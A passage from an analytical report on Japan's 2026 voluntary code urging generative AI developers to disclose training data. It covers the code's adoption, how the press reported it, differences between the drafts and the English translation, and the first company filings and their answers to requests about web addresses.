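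Only the corrections had to come before publication. Watanabe spoke of improving the questions and answers afterwards, and perhaps adding sample explanations. Okumura had suggested that the secretariat pick out good examples over time, without favouring companies or rights holders. This would help a company writing its first explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that officials do not review filings, since they cannot recommend a real company's explanation without judging it. They could avoid this problem by inventing examples, as they had for the sample disclosures.

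The promise to revise the code was the least definite. The August draft asks companies to review their own entries every year as a general rule, but sets no interval for the government to review the code. It provides for changes when the government considers them necessary. No one decided who would carry out the frequent checks that Atsushi Okada wanted. Fukuda ended by saying that officials would be in touch later about the panel's future dates "or handling" (扱い), which left open whether the panel would meet again.

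### Publication in summer, application perhaps in autumn

Watanabe asked for a text that the government could publish soon. Director-General Nakahara closed the meeting by promising to publish it during the summer, after consulting Watanabe.

Nakahara was much more cautious about when the code would begin to apply. He said around autumn was one option under consideration, and twice added that officials would pay careful attention to the circumstances of those affected. He did not explain what it would mean for a voluntary code to "apply". The most natural reading is that it would apply once the secretariat started accepting filings, because nothing else in the code needs a starting date.

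He described the ultimate aim as a virtuous circle in which AI businesses grow and creators keep producing new work. He noted that both industries are among the seventeen priority fields associated with Prime Minister Takaichi. That helps to explain why his office had tried so hard to keep the support of both sides, and why it was reluctant to set a date that either might resent.

The software industry wanted more time. The BSA (2026), whose comments of 20 August asked the government not to rush, also sent several requests about the wording that was now in Watanabe's hands:

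- The item asking companies not to infringe intellectual property when they use data should no longer mention training, or the code should state that the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance remains unchanged. Otherwise readers might think that lawful training was an infringement.
- The exemption for a chatbot that a company offers only to its customers should also cover prospective customers and similar groups, such as people thinking of moving to a city or visitors to a hospital.
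- Companies should use watermarks and similar measures "to the extent reasonably feasible" instead of wherever possible.
- Companies should review their principles for protecting intellectual property every five years, not every year.

The second request had the strongest case. A city hall cannot list everyone who might move to the city, and a chatbot that answers their questions from the city's own documents is unlikely to harm an illustrator. But the proposed wording, people with "specific and identifiable attributes", could cover a very wide group, because almost any website visitor is a prospective customer of something. The request for a five-year interval was harder to defend because panel members had just said that the technology was moving too fast for a fixed text.

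### How the press reported the approval

On the day of the meeting, Jiji Press published an English report headlined "Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data". The first sentence uses "urging" instead, and Jiji later described the code as nonbinding. But it repeated the headline's mistake further down, writing that the first principle "requires" businesses to disclose their models and training data, when the draft calls for only an outline of these. Jiji's shorter version on the website Nippon.com ends before the statement that companies need not disclose sensitive information, so its readers had less information to correct the headline. Jiji's report on the adoption a week later did mention an outline.

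Jiji also blurred the difference between accepting the code and complying with it. It reported that firms deciding to comply would announce this and notify the government. Under the draft, a company files when it accepts the code, even if it declines to follow one of the three principles and explains why. A reader relying on the report could mistake the government's list of filers for a list of companies that follow all three.

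A Kyodo report, which Japan Today published as *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, was more careful about the code's force. It used "urge", said there were no penalties and described the draft as "largely approved". But it also said rights holders and AI users could find out whether copyrighted works were in the training data, whereas the draft's footnotes limit requests to web addresses. For rights holders, Jiji correctly referred to "certain webpages". Kyodo's mistake supports Okumura's complaint that the footnotes were hard to follow.

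Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, made the same mistake in its 20 August report on the approval. It also presented legal proceedings and a link to the work as alternative grounds for a request, but the draft requires both. It reported that the code was due to apply from autumn, which Nakahara had presented only as an option.

Akahata's *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026), roughly "generative AI regulation gutted", took the opposite line from Jiji's "require". It objected that the code had no legal force or penalties, left rights holders unprotected and strongly reflected the wishes of business. The minutes partly support the last point, since officials said they had based the new exemptions on needs that companies described to them, and Yosuke Okada welcomed the result. But "gutted" suggests that penalties were removed, and the December draft had none. Akahata also did not mention that officials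 had kept Principles 2 and 3 after the software and electronics industries asked them not to.

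## Adoption on 25 August 2026 and the first company filings

On Tuesday 25 August, within a week of the panel's approval, Onoda, the minister of state responsible for intellectual property strategy, told a press conference that the government had drawn up the code that day. Onoda cited the spirit of the AI promotion act as its basis. 春夏冬, the editor of a small Japanese news site, quotes the minister as hoping for a virtuous circle in which people can use generative AI safely, use it more and so help its development. A week earlier, Director-General Nakahara had described to the panel a circle in which creators also kept producing new work, but the quoted part of Onoda's remarks does not mention creators.

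### Who adopted the code

In its notice of that day's events, the National Diet Library wrote that the IP Strategy Headquarters "published" (公表) the code. Jiji Press wrote that the government "adopted" it, and Onoda used 策定, which means drawing up a plan or policy. None of these accounts mentions a meeting of the Headquarters or a Cabinet decision. The panel did not meet again either, as its August meeting was still the latest when 春夏冬 wrote at the end of October. Most likely, officials settled the last corrections with the panel's chair, Toshiya Watanabe, and put the text on the government's website in the Headquarters' name.

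The code is not legally binding, so adopting it at a formal meeting would have made no legal difference. A meeting might have given it more political weight, because the Prime Minister heads the Headquarters, and a foreign company may pay more attention to a document that a head of government has approved in person. The simpler procedure does have an advantage for the drafters, because officials can probably use it again to revise the code quietly. The code provides for "appropriate measures", including revision, without naming the body that would take them.

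A company can file after accepting only part of the code, as Jiji correctly reported that day. Under Principles 2 and 3, a company asked whether a web address is in its data answers only the person who asked, and its answer is not a statement about infringement. Jiji was therefore wrong to write that companies would "make public" whether their data included information that could lead to copyright infringement.

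### What changed between 18 and 25 August

The final Japanese text has fourteen pages, the same as the Cabinet Office's August draft. The office's English version of the final text differs in substance from that Japanese draft in several places.

| Passage | August draft, in Japanese | Final code, in English |
|---|---|---|
| "Program" in Principles 2 and 3 | Instructions to a computer that together produce a result | No definition |
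| "Content" in Principle 3 | As defined in a 2004 law on promoting content | No reference to the law |
| Footnotes on reference information | The principles are not meant for asking whether a work itself was among the material crawled | They are not meant for asking this "beyond the scope of" the reference information |
| Layout of the guidance on Principle 3 | Bullet points divided differently from those under Principle 2 | The same division as under Principle 2 |
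| Reason for publishing a policy on requests | To avoid an "excessive burden" (過大な負担) | No mention of a burden |
| Note on a company's litigation strategy | Under Principle 2 only | Under Principles 2 and 3 |

Three of these changes correspond to requests from panel members. Yoshiyuki Tamura had questioned the definition of "program", and without that definition, a faulty program that copies somebody's work clearly belongs on the list. Koji Okumura had asked for clearer footnotes and a consistent layout. The missing reference to the 2004 law is also consistent with these requests, because officials had taken the definition of "program" from that law too.

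The new footnotes are clearer in substance, but the one under Principle 2 contains an error in English. It refers to "typical terms of service examples", whereas the August draft refers to the typical examples in the code's own detailed rules (細則). The error could mislead a foreign lawyer into looking for terms of service.

The note on litigation strategy is more puzzling. It lets a company that would be the opposing party in a legal case consider its own strategy when deciding how to respond. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Okumura asked on 18 August whether officials had left the note out of Principle 3 on purpose, since users have to promise not to take the answer to court, and officials said they had. They are unlikely to have changed their minds unprompted within a week.

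Somebody seems to have copied the sentence containing the note from the earlier principle into Principle 3. In the English version, that sentence is identical under both principles except for the principle's number, while the next passage, on fees and caps, is worded differently under each. The copying could have happened when officials made the two layouts match, in which case the official Japanese text also has the note. A translation slip is more likely, because the same part of the English version also refers to "Principle 2" where it should refer to Principle 3.

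A company relying on the English version could cite its litigation strategy to refuse to answer a user who has already promised not to use the answer in court. It should check the official Japanese text first. It should also check the Japanese for the words about an excessive burden, which are missing from the English. A translator may have left them out, since nobody at the August meeting asked officials to delete them and the English version still lets a company consider cost when it sets its policy.

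### Reactions from industry, the press and the public

The software industry's letter of 20 August reached officials with only two full working days left before publication. None of the wording changes that the BSA requested appears in the final English version. For example, companies still have to review their intellectual property principles every year, and the example of an exempt chatbot still covers only a company's customers. The BSA mentions a recent meeting with the secretariat in the letter, so it had access to the drafters. It had already won the two changes it welcomed most, the narrower coverage and the statement that the code is not binding. Its requests in the last week may have failed as much because of timing as because officials disagreed.

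The association mainly objected that Principles 2 and 3 use questions about input to address a problem with output. It argued that existing law already offers a remedy if a generated image infringes a copyright, and that "the inputs are not relevant to the copyright liability framework". That claim is too strong for Japan, where training data can help to prove reliance. The association could more reasonably have argued that an answer about one web address would often be weak evidence.

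A careful lawyer would not share the association's fear that the code makes lawful training look unlawful, because Article 30-4 still applies. But the sentence the association had proposed about the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance would have done no harm, and it might have helped foreign developers unfamiliar with that guidance.

Akahata, the Communist Party newspaper that had called the rules gutted, complained under a subheading about rights protection being "left behind" (置き去り). It correctly noted that all three principles expressly rule out forced disclosure of sensitive information, a repetition officials had added only in August. But a voluntary code could not have forced disclosure anyway, so removing that wording would have done little for rights holders.

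Doubts about a non-binding code also appeared outside the opposition press. On 1 September, *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026), an article on a video game news site, reported that the Japanese public was sceptical because the code was not binding. The secretariat's digest of the public consultation doesn't show how widespread that view was, because it includes no count of opinions.

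In seminar slides explaining the August draft to companies, the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe describes the code as a way of seeing what a company can explain when clients, rights holders or users ask, not as a system for reducing infringement to zero. By that more modest standard, the quality of the explanations matters more than the number of companies that file.

### How a company files

The secretariat began accepting filings on Monday 26 October, two months after adoption. In August, Nakahara had left the date open, saying only that autumn was one option.

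A company fills in a short form with its name, its representative, a contact person and the web address of its disclosures, then emails it. A company that has trouble publishing on its own site can send the material to the Cabinet Office, which will put it on the government's website, according to 春夏冬. This should help very small businesses, which might otherwise have needed a suitable website before they could file.

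Before adding a company to the public list, officials confirm that it is in business and that its page contains the information about acceptance, according to the notes on the Cabinet Office's form. They do not compare that information with the code, so a company with a poor explanation could still be listed. Officials publish only the company's name and web address, not the contact person's details.

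### The first five companies

The list had five names when the secretariat updated it on 27 October: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models. All five had filed on the first day. The secretariat warned that a filing could take some time to appear, so the list may have grown since.

Google was the only large foreign developer among them. OpenAI was missing, although its video model Sora 2 had alarmed the panel a year earlier and the anti-piracy body CODA had been negotiating with the company. Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were also missing. Their absence one day after filing opened is weak evidence that they refused to file, since a global company may need longer to prepare a disclosure for one country. But it made the list of little use at first to a publisher who wanted to compare the largest services.

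Many Japanese companies were missing from the October list too. In April, ABEJA had presented the objections of eleven startups, and its paper also names Algomatic, HRBrain, AIdeaLab, Elith, Stockmark, Soracom, NexaScience, ugo, Laboro.AI and Ridge-i. None of these ten was listed, and neither was Preferred Networks, where panel member Masaaki Fukuda is an executive. Some of these companies may fall outside the code's definitions, at least for some of their products, but the list doesn't show whether they do.

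In November 2025, the panel predicted that large foreign platforms would either ignore the code or give explanations to avoid complying with any of its items, while Japanese companies would comply. The first filings matched only part of this prediction.

| Company | Requests under Principles 2 and 3 | Reason or condition | What else it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Will not answer | Technical limits, trade secrets and safety | A list of its crawlers and a control for website owners |
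| ABEJA | Will not answer | It does not hold the addresses that were crawled | Some of its training datasets are public |
| SB Intuitions | Will answer | As far as it considers reasonable, given its records | A published policy and an online form |

春夏冬 compiled these answers from the companies' disclosures. An American company and a Japanese one refused, and another Japanese company agreed to answer. Google's disclosure does cover the items in Principle 1 for its foundation models and for the generative AI services it offers the public in Japan.

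### Google's reasons

Under Principle 1, Google describes Google-Extended, a control that lets website owners choose whether Google may use their content for purposes such as training. A separate control for training solves the problem Tamura raised in April, that the same crawlers serve both search and training, as long as sites that refuse training keep their place in the search results. The control applies only to future use, and a newspaper cannot use it to find out whether a model has already been trained on its articles.

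That is what Principle 2 is for, and Google declined to follow it. According to 春夏冬, Google described disclosure by individual web address as a framework that does not reflect "current technical realities". The wording is close to the code's own. In a passage on explanations, the drafters give a principle being "inconsistent with technological realities" as an example of a reason for not following it. Google then gave three more specific reasons:

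- A foundation model is not a database that keeps its training data, and neither the original data nor the web addresses are stored in it.
- Google currently has no mechanism for reliably telling outsiders whether it used a particular web address in training.
- Publishing the information could reveal trade secrets or information about safety.

The first reason repeats what the BSA told the panel in April. It has the same weakness, because an artist's request concerns the company's records, not the model.

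The second reason is better because it concerns what Google can find out. But the word "currently" leaves it unclear whether an answer is technically impossible or Google has no system yet. If Google has no system yet, the code expects a date for completing one. 春夏冬 points out that Google argued on technical grounds and gave no date, and the secretariat will not decide which reading is right.

Google's third reason makes the dispute of little practical importance, because the code lets any company withhold such information without proving that it is secret. The code does expect sincere discussion before a company refuses, and announcing a refusal in advance rules that out. Google could reply that this expectation applies only to companies that have agreed to follow Principle 2.

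How much an artist loses depends on what the artist asks. In the code's example, the artist asks whether the company's crawler targeted a whole domain. Google collects pages from so much of the public web that the answer would probably be "yes" for most sites that had not refused, which would prove little. The artist would learn more by asking about one page, but the technical objection is also most convincing for that question.

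### ABEJA and SB Intuitions

ABEJA gave a simpler reason for refusing, saying that it does not have the web addresses. This is consistent with what its lawyer, Furukawa, had told the panel about crawler logs, but Furukawa had also accepted that a company could check its crawling list for a top domain. Taken literally, ABEJA's statement means that it has no such list for its own datasets. But ABEJA may mean only the addresses of individual pages, which would not explain why it will not answer questions about domains.

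ABEJA could have accepted Principle 2 and told each person who asked that it had no records to check, because the principle covers only information that a company can easily access and verify. The outcome for the artist would have been much the same, but ABEJA would have had to receive and read the requests. By refusing, it avoids that work, which Furukawa had described as a serious burden for startups.

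ABEJA suggests that people search the training datasets it has made public. This could be more informative for an illustrator than a yes-or-no answer, because a search might turn up a particular picture. But only some of the datasets are public, so an illustrator who doesn't find the picture can't conclude that ABEJA never used it.

SB Intuitions accepted both principles for its Sarashina3 series of models and some other products. It will tell rights holders and users whether an address they name is in its training or validation data, or among the sources of that data. It has also published a policy describing the scope of its answers and approximate response times. The code encourages companies to publish such a policy, but nobody had yet shown the panel one in practice.

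This helps to answer Atsushi Okada's question in April about whether such requests were impossible, difficult or manageable, since at least one developer of language models considers them manageable. But the company promises to answer only to the extent it judges reasonable given how it has kept its records. If those records are thin, it could answer "unknown" to many requests and still follow all three principles. Its answers, especially about older data, will show how useful the promise is.

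Customers can also compare the companies on this difference, as the drafters had hoped. A publisher choosing a language model for its own staff could reasonably prefer SB Intuitions because it answers requests and the other two companies do not. The publisher would have to open each company's page to find this out, because the government's list includes all three without showing which one answers requests.

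### The promised questions and answers

Officials had told the panel in August that they would work on a set of frequently asked questions (FAQ). On 25 August the government published the code and the sample disclosures, each in Japanese and English, but no FAQ. 春夏冬's account of the first filings, published on 29 October, describes the filing procedure in detail but does not mention an FAQ either.

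The first five companies therefore probably filed without them. Google's explanation shows why having them would have helped. Officials could have explained in general terms how to distinguish a missing mechanism from technical impossibility, and whether a company can refuse all requests in advance by citing trade secrets. This would not have broken their rule against reviewing a particular company's filing.

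### Government steps since adoption

On 23 October, three days before filing opened, a reporter asked the digital minister, Furukawa (not the ABEJA lawyer of the same name), about the code's significance. Furukawa said the government wanted both to promote generative AI and to protect intellectual property, and would check the state of filings and follow up. The minister added that the code would need a "version up" from time to time, which confirmed what officials had told the panel about revision. Furukawa did not give a date for a revision or say how few filings would be too few.

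The Digital Agency is considering changes to its guidelines on generative AI for government bodies, and 春夏冬 reports that one issue is whether to incorporate material from other guidelines, including the code. If the agency includes material from the code, ministries might start asking suppliers about their filings. This could create the pressure in government tenders that Yosuke Okada warned against in August, even though the code itself would stay the same. The effect would depend largely on whether the agency treated a good explanation as equal to compliance, since ABEJA and Google have both chosen to explain.

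The government has also begun to revise the AI promotion act itself. On 27 November, one of its AI strategy panels outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's authority over AI companies and introduce penalties, as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. Under the existing act, the government can investigate AI service providers and give them guidance, but its powers are weak. The outline would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji thought the government had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

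Jiji's report does not mention copyright or the disclosure of training data, so the penalties would apparently not apply to a company that ignored the code or refused every request under it. The revision would still weaken the November 2025 argument that anyone who wanted penalties was asking for a different AI law, because the government is now drafting such a law, though to deal with a different danger.

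The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. Supporters of the minimal legal duties on robots.txt and transparency that Kensaku Fukui had proposed will soon be able to ask the Diet to add them to the bill.
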